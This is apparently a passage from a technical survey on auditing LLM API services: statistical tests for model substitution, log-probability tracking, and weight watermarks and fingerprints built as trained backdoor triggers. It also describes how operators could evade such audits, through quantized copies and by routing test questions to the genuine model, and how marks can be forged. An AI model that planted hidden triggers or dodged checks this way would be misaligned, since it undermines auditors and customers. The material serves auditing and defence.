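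With 50 answers per question, the test that counts short answers was right more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four claimed models that Miao and colleagues studied in detail. The full experiment covered 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute. The substitute was always a different named model, so the results don't show whether the test would detect a quantized copy of the claimed model.

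### Comparing whole answers

Counting works only when the same answers keep recurring. For free text, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two answers are:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two answers from the reference, b and b′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average over many such pairs. All answers in a comparison are to the same prompt. The MMD is large when answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do.

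The simplest kernel gives 1 to a pair of identical answers and 0 to any other pair. Wang and colleagues use it to compare which software tools a model chooses to call. In the color example, if the observed shares are the true probabilities, two reference answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Two service answers match with probability 0.36, and an answer from one source matches an answer from the other with probability 0.38. The MMD is therefore 0.46 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.06, whereas it would be 0 for identical sources.

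This kernel fails on long answers, which almost never match exactly. Gao and colleagues instead use the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token or character, so answers that share an opening count as partly similar. It needed fewer samples than the alternatives they tried, but it can miss differences between models. Suppose one model answers "red car" or "blue van", each half the time, and another answers "red van" or "blue car", each half the time. Every word appears in its position equally often for both models, so a word-by-word comparison gives an MMD of 0 even though the models never give the same answer.

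To find the p-value, the tester can pool the two samples, shuffle them into two random groups and recalculate the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If the sources are identical, it makes no difference which source each answer came from, so the real MMD should be typical of the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one.

Gao and colleagues reported a median power of 77% using about 250 answers per source, ten for each of 25 prompts to continue a Wikipedia passage. The alterations included reducing the model to 4-bit or 8-bit precision and adding a text watermark. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit copies from 32-bit originals, but few customers would object to that change.

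### Checks of commercial Llama services in 2024

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 services, each offering one of four Llama models from one of nine companies. Besides the Wikipedia prompts, the smaller models received coding tasks and general instructions. Because 16-bit weights are a common and accepted choice, the researchers rejected a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference.

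The tests flagged 11 of the 31 services. Perplexity's services failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed them all. Percy Liang, one of the three authors, co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses. According to the paper, no tested provider saw the results before publication.

The failures don't show that providers had swapped models. Gao and colleagues print three continuations by Perplexity's Llama 3 8B of a passage about a book of interviews, and all three give the same publisher and city. Two also begin their description of the book with the same 16 words. The reference's continuations vary more. Perplexity could have produced this pattern with the right weights by sampling at a lower temperature than the 1 that the researchers requested. The MMD between Perplexity's version and the reference was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's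 GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a tester can't infer the cause of a difference from its size.

A large MMD does not always mean worse answers. On the coding tasks, differences in MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services.

### Ranking the service's answers

A tester who holds the weights can use them to score answers as well as to generate them. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do this in four steps:

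1. The tester sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the service, once each, and generates 100 answers to every prompt with the reference.
2. The reference scores all the answers. At each position it ranks every possible next token from most to least likely. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer made up entirely of first choices scores 0.
3. For each prompt, the tester calculates the share of reference answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
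4. The tester checks whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the reference model, its answer is simply one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If another model is running, it may often choose tokens that the reference considers unlikely, and the shares then bunch toward 1. The test measures unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

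ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest share. With four prompts, perfectly even shares would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The statistic adds up the squared distances from those positions.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with the MMD test, allowing each 100 requests to the service. The rank test was generally better at detecting full replacements of the model and always better at detecting hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

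Because the test uses each prompt only once, it can run on normal-looking traffic. But it requires the full weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model. The tester must also run the reference model with the same sampling settings as the service.

### Tracking a single token

A tester who can see log-probabilities needs far fewer answers. Estimating a probability of 0.6 from answers alone, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes about 2,400 answers. A single log-probability gives that probability directly, apart from small fluctuations caused by hardware and batching.

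Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, average out those fluctuations. They send the prompt "x" several times, request one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They repeat this later and calculate

S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where m is the number of tokens recorded, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the earlier and later batches. A shuffling procedure like the one for the MMD gives the p-value.

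In tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, with ten requests per batch, the method had an AUC of 0.915 for telling altered models from unaltered ones, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. It often detected a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. They monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They couldn't confirm what had happened. Of the four providers they contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

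A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a test that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. If the model's raw scores for the two tokens differ by 0.01, the leading token has barely more than half of their combined probability at temperature 1, but is about 22,000 times as likely as the other at temperature 0.001. At such a low temperature, a tiny change to the weights that breaks a tie can therefore turn a mixture of two answers into a single answer.

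The tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then samples five of these prompts 50 times each, and later checks the service by requesting three new answers to each. On altered small models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest text-only competitor, a temperature-0 version of the MMD test, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

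Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in eight of 53 commercial services. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B.

Both tracking methods compare a service's current outputs with its earlier outputs. They could compare the service with a trusted copy of the model instead, but then differences in hardware and software between the service and the copy would also affect the result.

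### Access and cost

The table shows what each test needs. Costs are for a single check, except in the last two rows, where they cover a year of hourly checks.

| Test | What the service returns | Reference | Requests per check | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting short answers (Miao and colleagues) | Text | A trusted service | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048, plus $0.06 to $0.96 once for the reference |
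| MMD (Gao and colleagues) | Text | Weights or trusted answers | 200 to 250 | Under $1 |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | Text | Weights on the tester's machine | 100 | Not given; needs 10,000 local answers |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | The service's earlier output | 10 | $0.14 a year |
| Tracking near-ties | Text at temperature 0 | The service's earlier answers | 15 | $2.20 a year |

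### Why quantized copies are hard to detect

Cai and colleagues asked how these checks would fare against an operator with something to hide. Their operator might serve a quantized copy, send only some requests to the substitute, recognize well-known test questions and answer them with the genuine model, or withhold information such as log-probabilities. The quantized copy alone defeated most of the checks that use only text:

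- **Writing style.** Classifiers of the kind that Sun and colleagues built were right 48% to 52% of the time when choosing between an original and its 8-bit copy, where guessing would give 50%. Similar classifiers reach about 80% on larger and smaller models from one series.
- **Asking the model.** When asked for their size or precision, models were right less than 5% of the time.
- **Benchmark scores.** On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. Some gaps were larger. Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test, but an operator who doesn't disclose the temperature could blame the drop on that.
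- **MMD.** For smaller models, the test's power against 8-bit copies stayed below 20%. It did better on larger models, but not when the copy answered only a fifth of the requests.

Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities the strongest evidence available without special hardware. But this evidence is noisy. In their measurements, the same model gave different log-probabilities on different chips and under different serving software.

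Quantization is hard to detect because it changes a model's answers so little. It rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values, at most 256 in an 8-bit format and 16 in a 4-bit format. The rounding errors are small and go in both directions, so they partly cancel out when the model adds up thousands of terms, and most token probabilities change only slightly.

A tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect a difference one tenth as large. Suppose the reference model chooses a certain word 50% of the time and an unrelated model chooses it 70% of the time. Detecting that difference with 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate takes about 90 answers from each model. If a quantized copy chooses the word 52% of the time, the tester needs about 9,800 from each.

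Studies disagree about how well the MMD test works. Gao and colleagues found it strong against 8-bit copies, but Cai and colleagues found it weak for smaller models, even though both used 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token answers. One possible reason is that Cai and colleagues calculated p-values by shuffling, whereas Gao and colleagues drew fresh samples from the reference, and they note that shuffling can reduce power.

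Zhu and colleagues' results are closer to the pessimistic ones. They averaged each test's power as the share of requests answered by a substituted copy rose from none to all. A useless test would score about 0.05 and a perfect one close to 1. Against 4-bit copies of three small models, the rank test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 and the MMD test between 0.21 and 0.63. Against 8-bit copies, neither scored above 0.16.

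Better questions may help more than larger samples. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen3 model with a 16-bit reference and found that detection depended on the question and the model. With the right question, the test detected the copy and raised no false alarm between two runs of the 16-bit version. Prompts that produce near-ties between possible next tokens might also work well because they magnify small shifts. But the altered models in both tracking studies had been fine-tuned, stripped of some weights or given random noise, and none was quantized.

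### Honest reasons for a mismatch

An honest service can differ from the reference for many reasons, of which batching and hardware are the hardest to avoid. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same Llama model on two kinds of Nvidia chip, the MMD test rejected it in 14% of trials and the rank test in 9%, although both should have rejected it in 5%.

Formatting can cause larger errors. The MMD test rejected Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B in every trial. Zhu and colleagues found that the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. The rank test had rejected the service in only 19% of trials before the fix.

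Providers also choose different sampling settings. Some exclude unlikely tokens, and some apply a presence penalty, which lowers the score of any token that the answer already contains. *API-TAIL* reports that the developer of one model applies such a penalty on its own service. A test that treated the penalty as a sign of substitution would wrongly flag that service.

Hidden system prompts also change the answers, and a tester who sees only text can't tell whether a hidden prompt or a different model caused the change. Sometimes the operator doesn't know that anything is wrong. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

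Testers can remove some of these differences in advance, for example by setting the temperature explicitly and trimming spaces. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts the MMD and rank tests with checks that remove the randomness of sampling by using a shared seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. These checks can compare individual answers, but the operator has to use a seed that the tester knows.

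To account for the remaining differences, a tester can measure how much answers vary when the model is the same. Fang and colleagues question the reference model twice and set their limit from the differences between its two sets of answers. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that service.

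A tester can also widen H₀ to include several honest configurations, as Gao and colleagues did with 16-bit and 32-bit weights. They set the false-positive rate at 1% for each comparison and flagged a service only if it failed both. An honest service was therefore flagged at most 1% of the time, because one of the comparisons used its actual precision. The same reasoning applies to any number of configurations, as long as they include the one the service uses.

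Researchers disagree about whether a test should flag a change in temperature. Zhu and colleagues count their test's sensitivity to temperature as an advantage, because a customer who requests one temperature should not get another. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* treats a modest change as honest, and its method doesn't flag it.

A test that tolerates more differences will miss more substitutes. *API-TAIL* adjusted the MMD and rank tests to accept between 16 and 19 honest configurations. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test had any power to detect a closely related substitute that answered a tenth of the requests.

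## How is an identifying mark built into a model's weights?

An equality test relies on existing differences between two models, and some of these are tiny. A developer can instead create a difference by training a secret behavior, called a weight watermark, into a model before releasing it. Most researchers who design these watermarks want to help developers recognize copies that others make of their models.

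### From secret numbers to secret questions

Reading the earliest marks required access to the weights. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid 256 bits in one layer of an image-recognition network. Their secret key is a table of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies the layer's weights by the numbers in row j and adds up the results:

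bⱼ = 1 if Σ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Here wᵢ is a weight (averaged over the layer's filters) and Xⱼᵢ is the key's number for that weight. Suppose three weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and the key's row is 1, 2 and −1. The sum is 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.2, so the bit is 0. If the owner wants a 1, training could move the second weight to −0.05, which would raise the sum to 0.1.

Editing the weights of a finished network in this way made it worse at recognizing images. Uchida and colleagues therefore trained the network both to classify images and to store the bits in its weights. Large networks have more weights than their task needs, so training can usually find values that do both. The marked network misclassified 7.97% of test images, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one.

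*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) describes a mark that can be checked with only query access. The owner picks a secret set of inputs, assigns each one a wrong label, and trains the network to give those labels. Security researchers call such hidden behavior a backdoor and had mostly treated it as an attack. To check a suspect network, the owner sends it the secret inputs and counts how many of the wrong labels come back, since nothing in an unrelated network's training would teach it those labels.

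### Training a secret exchange into a language model

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to models that generate text. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer writes ten secret questions. Each contains a random string of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, and all ten have the same answer, the Japanese word for hedgehog.
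2. The developer adds 50 ordinary instructions with normal answers, so that the model doesn't start producing nonsense.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on these 60 examples. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, this took less than a minute on one Nvidia A100 chip.
4. Later, the developer sends the secret questions to a suspect service and counts how often it answers "hedgehog".

In the most reliable version of the method, the developer checks a suspect model by attaching a small private network to it, which requires access to the suspect's weights. The version that needs only query access changes all of the model's weights, and at first it lowered benchmark scores. The researchers suspected that the model was needlessly learning the random strings themselves, so they placed each string inside a normal-looking conversation and trained the model only on the answer. This largely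 solved the problem.

In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2025) sent marked models 500 random inputs in the same format as the secret questions. Llama 2 7B gave the secret answer to about 66% of them and Vicuna 7B to about 83%, but Gemma 7B never did. The first two models had apparently learned to react to the surrounding conversation as well as to the secret string. This makes the secret answer much easier for a stranger to discover, though it doesn't make unmarked models look marked.

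Cai, Yu and colleagues removed the conversation and built the question from under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries that appear rarely or never in a model's training data. The model has learned little about these tokens, so giving them a new meaning changes little else. The researchers found them by comparing each token's row in the model's output layer with the rows of tokens known to be unused, and keeping the closest 2%. The question is a random sequence of 11 to 15 such tokens, and the answer is a sequence of five more. Random sequences of the same length triggered the mark at most 5.6% of the time in the four models tested, and never in two of them.

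### Secret questions that look ordinary

An operator can easily notice a question made of rare tokens. A developer may also need many secret pairs, because proving a claim with one can make it public. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each pair is useless after one check, since other operators could then filter it out.

Training a model to give random answers to many ordinary questions damages it, because it has already learned sensible answers and replacing them requires large changes to the weights. Nasery and colleagues instead choose answers that are sensible but uncommon. For example, when asked for the official language of Germany, the model gives the secret answer "Deutsch" rather than "German".

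To choose a secret answer, they rank the possible next tokens by probability and set aside the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to at least 80%. They then pick one of the next three tokens at random. For example, if the probabilities are 0.55, 0.30, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 and so on, the first two add up to 0.85, so the secret answer is the third, fourth or fifth token. Across all their questions, the original model gave the secret answer an average probability of 1.4%.

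They also kept the weights close to their original values during training and added text generated by the original model to the training data. With these precautions, they put 24,576 pairs into Llama 3.1 8B with little loss in benchmark scores. Earlier methods could add only a few hundred pairs before performance fell noticeably.

Sensible answers are more likely to appear by chance, but a large number of pairs makes up for this. The developer picks each answer at random from three candidates, so a model whose makers don't know the choice can match it with a probability of at most 1/3. If the developer claims a match only when more than m of M answers agree, Nasery and colleagues bound the false-positive rate by

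exp[−(2/M)(m − M/3)²]

With a threshold of half, the bound is about 1 in 260 for 100 pairs and about 1 in 10²⁴ for 1,000 pairs.

*ImF* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) hides the owner's identity in the answer and makes the whole exchange read naturally. The method first converts the identity into a string of bits. A text generator normally draws each word at random, but this one sorts the candidate words into groups of roughly equal total probability and uses the bits to choose a group. With four groups, for example, two bits choose the next word's group.

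A language model then writes a detailed question to fit the answer. Wu and colleagues revise the question until the unmarked model no longer gives the secret answer. In one pair, the question asks for a summary, about ten words long, of environmental discussions in scientific journals, and the mark is the particular summary the marked model has memorized.

### Forged marks and false claims

A strange reply doesn't prove that anyone trained the model to give it. Every language model gives odd answers to some questions, so a dishonest person can query a model until they find one and present it as their mark. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues) raises this objection to TRAP and ProFLingo, which search for unusual prompts without training the model. If several people can each find such a prompt, having one doesn't establish who owns the model.

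*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) makes forgery harder by preventing the claimant from choosing the answers. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but nobody can predict the number without running the function, or find a text that produces a chosen number.

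The developer writes ten questions and a numbered list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". To assign an answer to each question, the developer joins that question, all ten questions and the list of answers into one text and hashes it. The last byte of the result, a number from 0 to 255, selects the answer. Changing one question therefore changes the assigned answers to all ten. The developer then trains the model to give the assigned answers. Anyone who receives the questions and the list can repeat the calculation.

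The chance of a false match follows from the number of possible answers. Suppose there are m answers and the hash is equally likely to select any of them. An unmarked model's reply has nothing to do with the hash, so it matches the assigned answer with a probability of at most 1/m. If the claimant asks k questions and the selections are independent, the chance that all of them match is

(1/m) × (1/m) × … × (1/m) = m⁻ᵏ

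With m = 256 and k = 3, this is 1 in 16,777,216, or about 1 in 17 million.

An unmarked model is more likely to pass by chance if the claimant asks more questions and counts only the successes. If it matches each answer with a probability of 1/256, its chance of at least three matches in ten is about 1 in 140,000, because there are 120 ways to choose three questions from ten. Russinovich and colleagues require only two matches in ten, which the same model would reach about once in 1,500 checks. They calculate a rate of about 1 in 22,000, because the unmarked models they measured gave the assigned answer less than once in 1,000 tries. Matches can be rarer than 1 in 256 because a model can reply with words that aren't on the list.

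These figures also assume that the claimant makes a single attempt. A forger could collect ten questions that a model reliably answers with phrases from the list, then reorder the list repeatedly. Each new order changes the hashes and gives the forger another chance without querying the model again. With a chance of 1 in 1,500 per attempt, an ordinary computer would soon find an order that passes the two-match rule. Requiring all ten answers to match would raise the expected number of attempts to about 10²⁴.

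A dated commitment prevents this trick. Adi and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked vault that the owner gives to someone who can't see inside, and whose contents the owner can't later change. A developer who commits to the questions and answers before releasing a model can open the commitment during a dispute. A forger who searched for a match afterward has no commitment from before the release. This meets one of Adi and colleagues' requirements for a watermark, that nobody can prepare a secret in advance that matches models they have never seen.

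A false claimant can also train a real mark into someone else's model. In one experiment in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, researchers added three marks to a Llama 2 model, one after another, and could still read all three after further fine-tuning. Finding a mark therefore doesn't show that its owner created the model. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by date. If one company builds on another's marked model and adds its own mark, both marks may appear in later copies, but only the original developer's mark appears in the earliest release. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) note that a court would probably want other evidence, such as training records or electricity bills.

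Xiong and colleagues propose that an outside registration authority pick a random key from about 10³⁸ possibilities and use it to generate an encoder, a program that scrambles text. The developer trains the model to recover the original text from the scrambled version. In a dispute, a judge sends scrambled text to the suspect service and checks whether the replies resemble the originals. A developer can't invent a key after the fact, but everyone has to trust the authority and the judge.

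### Marks spread across many answers

Text watermarks slightly change the choice of words in every answer, so detecting them requires no secret questions. In the common red-green method, the sampling software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green part and a red part. It then adds a fixed amount to the raw score of every green token before choosing the next token. Adding 2, for example, multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by about 7.4. The division changes as the text grows, so readers don't notice a preference for particular words.

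The person who checks the text uses the key to work out which tokens were green. If the key makes a share γ of the vocabulary green and a text of n tokens has a green share of g, the test statistic is approximately

z = (g − γ) / √[γ(1 − γ)/n]

Unmarked text gives values near 0, and values above 3 are rare.

If someone copies the weights and runs them with standard sampling software, nothing favors the green tokens and the watermark disappears.

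A developer can get around this by training the model to imitate its own watermarked output. Gloaguen and colleagues do this for only one subject area, which is French text in their main experiments. They train the model against a frozen copy of the original. On French text, it learns to match the copy's probabilities after the watermark has changed them, and on other text it learns to match the copy's normal probabilities. The preference for green tokens is then in the weights, so it appears whatever sampling software the operator uses.

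To check a service, the developer asks it 1,000 questions in French and combines the answers, which costs about $0.20 at GPT-5 prices. Using many questions makes even a weak preference detectable. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a model picks green tokens 51% of the time. One answer of 200 tokens would give an expected z of 0.28, but 1,000 such answers would give about 8.9. Subjects with many possible wordings work best, because the model can favor green tokens only where more than one token would fit.

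*GaussMark* (2025) skips the training and adds a small amount of random noise to some of the weights. The developer keeps the noise secret and later tests whether a text is statistically independent of it. A short calculation shows how such a test can work. If ε is the noise and g is the gradient, which describes how the log-probability of a text responds to each weight, then the noise changes that log-probability by about

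ε · g = Σ εᵢgᵢ

For a text unrelated to the noise, this sum is equally likely to be positive or negative. The noise makes the marked model more likely to produce certain texts, so its texts tend to give positive sums. The developer can add up the evidence from many texts.

Adding noise doesn't slow the model down, but checking for it takes a lot of computation because the developer has to run the full model on every text to calculate g. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adapted GaussMark to diffusion models, which don't have to write from left to right, and found that detection took too much computation to be practical. It also found GaussMark harder to detect than the paper's own text watermark when both reduced quality by the same amount. That result may not apply to the ordinary language models GaussMark was designed for.

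Xu and colleagues classify methods by purpose, so they count a signal in the weights as a text watermark if its main use is to trace text. The signal's location matters more to a tester, because a mark in the weights is copied along with them.

### Detection rates and effects on performance

The table gives results for marked models that nobody has altered since. How well each mark survives fine-tuning varies widely.

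| Mark | Size | Detection | Effect on ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 10 pairs | 100% of pairs on 15 models, as tested by Wu and colleagues | No average loss on 24 benchmarks for the improved version |
| UTF | 1 pair | 100% on 4 models | Little change on 2 benchmarks |
| Scalable fingerprints (Nasery and colleagues) | Up to 24,576 pairs | 100% on one model, as tested by Russinovich and colleagues | Small loss on a set of benchmarks |
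| ImF | 10 pairs | 100% of pairs on 15 models | Average down 1 point on one benchmark and up 3 on another |
| Chain & Hash | 10 pairs | Assigned answers had a probability of 94% to 100% on 4 models | Mostly small changes; largest fall 6.2%, on mathematics |
| French-text watermark (Gloaguen and colleagues) | 1,000 queries | Every check on 3 models | Average down by at most 1 point; coding score of the smallest model fell from 37% to 31% |

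Losses on individual tests can be larger than the average. ImF lowered one Llama 2 model's score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, from 67.3% to 61.7%. The time needed to add a mark also varies. Chain & Hash took about eight minutes on the base version of Llama 3 8B, but up to ten hours on the version trained to follow instructions, using eight A100 chips.

A system prompt can suppress a mark even if the operator doesn't know the mark exists. When Gloaguen and colleagues added a short prompt naming the company that runs the service, Instructional Fingerprinting failed every check on the smallest of three models and four of five on the next smallest. The scalable fingerprints failed on two of the three models after a prompt with only an instruction to acknowledge the user's question. The French-text watermark passed every check.

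Early versions of Russinovich and colleagues' marks similarly became undetectable under some system prompts, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. They then trained the model to give the secret answers under many system prompts. Afterward, questions made of random tokens worked almost perfectly under all seven prompts they tried, and natural-looking questions drew the secret answer with an average probability of 83%.

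### Who adds the mark and who keeps the secret

A developer looking for stolen copies can add the mark itself before the weights leave its control, keep the secret to itself, and query any service it suspects. Convincing someone else is harder. Under what Adi and colleagues call private verification, the developer must show its secret to a third party and trust that party not to pass it on. They also define public verification, in which the developer proves that the mark is there through an exchange of messages, without revealing the secret.

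A reseller's customer could benefit from the same arrangement if the developer put a different mark in each of its models, so that a cheap model couldn't pass for an expensive one, and kept the secrets from the reseller. Nasery and colleagues suggest also giving every company that hosts a model its own marked copy. A missing mark would then be evidence that the reseller had substituted another model, although fine-tuning or an unusual system prompt could also explain it.

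A mark is much weaker evidence when the tester distrusts the company that made it. Suppose a company has promised to serve a model that an outside evaluator has examined, and as proof offers ten secret questions that the model was trained to answer in a set way. The company can train the same ten answers into a cheaper model in minutes, and that model will also pass. The right answers show only that someone who knew the secret trained the model. A party to an international agreement would have the same problem with a mark made by the state it is checking.

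An evaluator could ask to add the mark instead, but the developer would have to let an outsider change its weights. The developer would still own the computers, so it might record the training examples and reuse them. It might also try to copy the mark to a substitute model by training it on the marked model's answers. The mark would have to be added before the evaluation so that the findings apply to the marked model.

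Even a trusted mark is better evidence of a model's lineage than of its exact identity, because developers design these marks to remain after someone fine-tunes a stolen copy. A copy that has lost its safety training could therefore still give all the right secret answers.

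## Do fingerprints and marks survive fine-tuning, merging and quantization?

A developer tracing a stolen model needs a fingerprint or mark that survives any changes the new operator makes to the weights. Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench, a benchmark described in *SoK*, to test how well fingerprints survive such changes. It starts from seven base models: Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and TinyLlama 1.1B. Of its 149 model instances, 65 have different weights, and most of those are derivatives posted on Hugging Face. The other 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models, each running in 12 configurations.

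The instances cover 13 kinds of change. Six alter the weights: instruction tuning, other full fine-tuning, parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which trains only a small number of weights), quantization, merging and distillation. The distilled models generally began with a base model's weights and then learned from another model's answers, so they count as descendants of the base model. The other seven leave the weights unchanged: three kinds of system prompt, different sampling settings, retrieved documents, a small model that rewords each question, and random noise added to the raw token scores.

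Shao and colleagues paired each of 13 possible source models with all 149 instances. They then used eight methods to judge whether the instance in each of the 1,937 pairs derived from the source model.

| Method | Access | What it compares | AUC | Related pairs detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | White-box | Spread of the attention weights in each layer | 0.995 | 99.2% |
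| HuRef | White-box | Combinations of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | White-box | Internal activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | White-box | Statistics of the model's gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Query only | Replies to prompts made for one model | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| MMD | Query only | Distributions of answers | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Query only | Replies to eight questions | 0.632 | 25.3% |
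| SEF | Query only | Average embedding of the answers | 0.581 | 28.2% |

PDF and HuRef, which read the weights directly, were almost perfect. Every query-only method did much worse. Roughly 86% of the pairs were unrelated, so a method that always answered "unrelated" would have been more accurate than LLMmap (about 84%) or TRAP (about 82%).

The next table gives the AUC for each kind of change. For changes that leave the weights alone, Shao and colleagues reported results only for the query-only methods.

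| Type of instance | Number | HuRef | PDF | REEF | Gradient | TRAP | MMD | LLMmap | SEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pretrained model | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Instruction tuning | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Other full fine-tuning | 18 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
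| Quantization | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Merging | 9 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Distillation | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| General system prompt | 14 | – | – | – | – | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Role-playing prompt | 14 | – | – | – | – | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 14 | – | – | – | – | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
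| Sampling settings | 21 | – | – | – | – | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Retrieved documents | 7 | – | – | – | – | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Reworded questions or added noise | 14 | – | – | – | – | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Fine-tuning generally hurt the query-only methods more than a new system prompt did. The MMD test's score fell to 0.51, about the same as guessing. This is unsurprising because Gao and colleagues designed the test to detect any difference between two models, and fine-tuning changes the model.

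The query-only methods also did worse when the source was a pretrained model that hadn't learned to follow instructions. TRAP's AUC was 0.889 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B but 0.504 for the pretrained version. Shao and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models answer more consistently, which gives a tester a clearer pattern to look for.

### Comparing models from the inside

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two models' activations, the numbers they compute internally. It runs the same 200 text samples through both models, records the activations at one layer, and checks whether samples with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.

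Let X be a table of the first model's activations, with one row per sample, and let Y be the same for the second model. The product K = XXᵀ contains a similarity score for every pair of samples, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the second model. The comparison, called centered kernel alignment, is

CKA(X, Y) = tr(KHLH) / √[tr(KHKH) × tr(LHLH)]

where H subtracts averages and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The result is 1 if the two models have the same pattern of similarities and near 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

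This score doesn't change if someone rearranges a model's internal units to disguise it. Rearranging them multiplies X by a permutation matrix P, and (XP)(XP)ᵀ = XPPᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The score can also compare layers of different widths, because the sizes of K and L depend only on the number of samples.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models derived from Llama 2 7B had an average similarity of 0.96 to it, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2 7B that was trained on about 700 billion more tokens, mostly code and mathematical text, scored 0.996. A merged model scored between 0.94 and 0.96 against three models that went into it.

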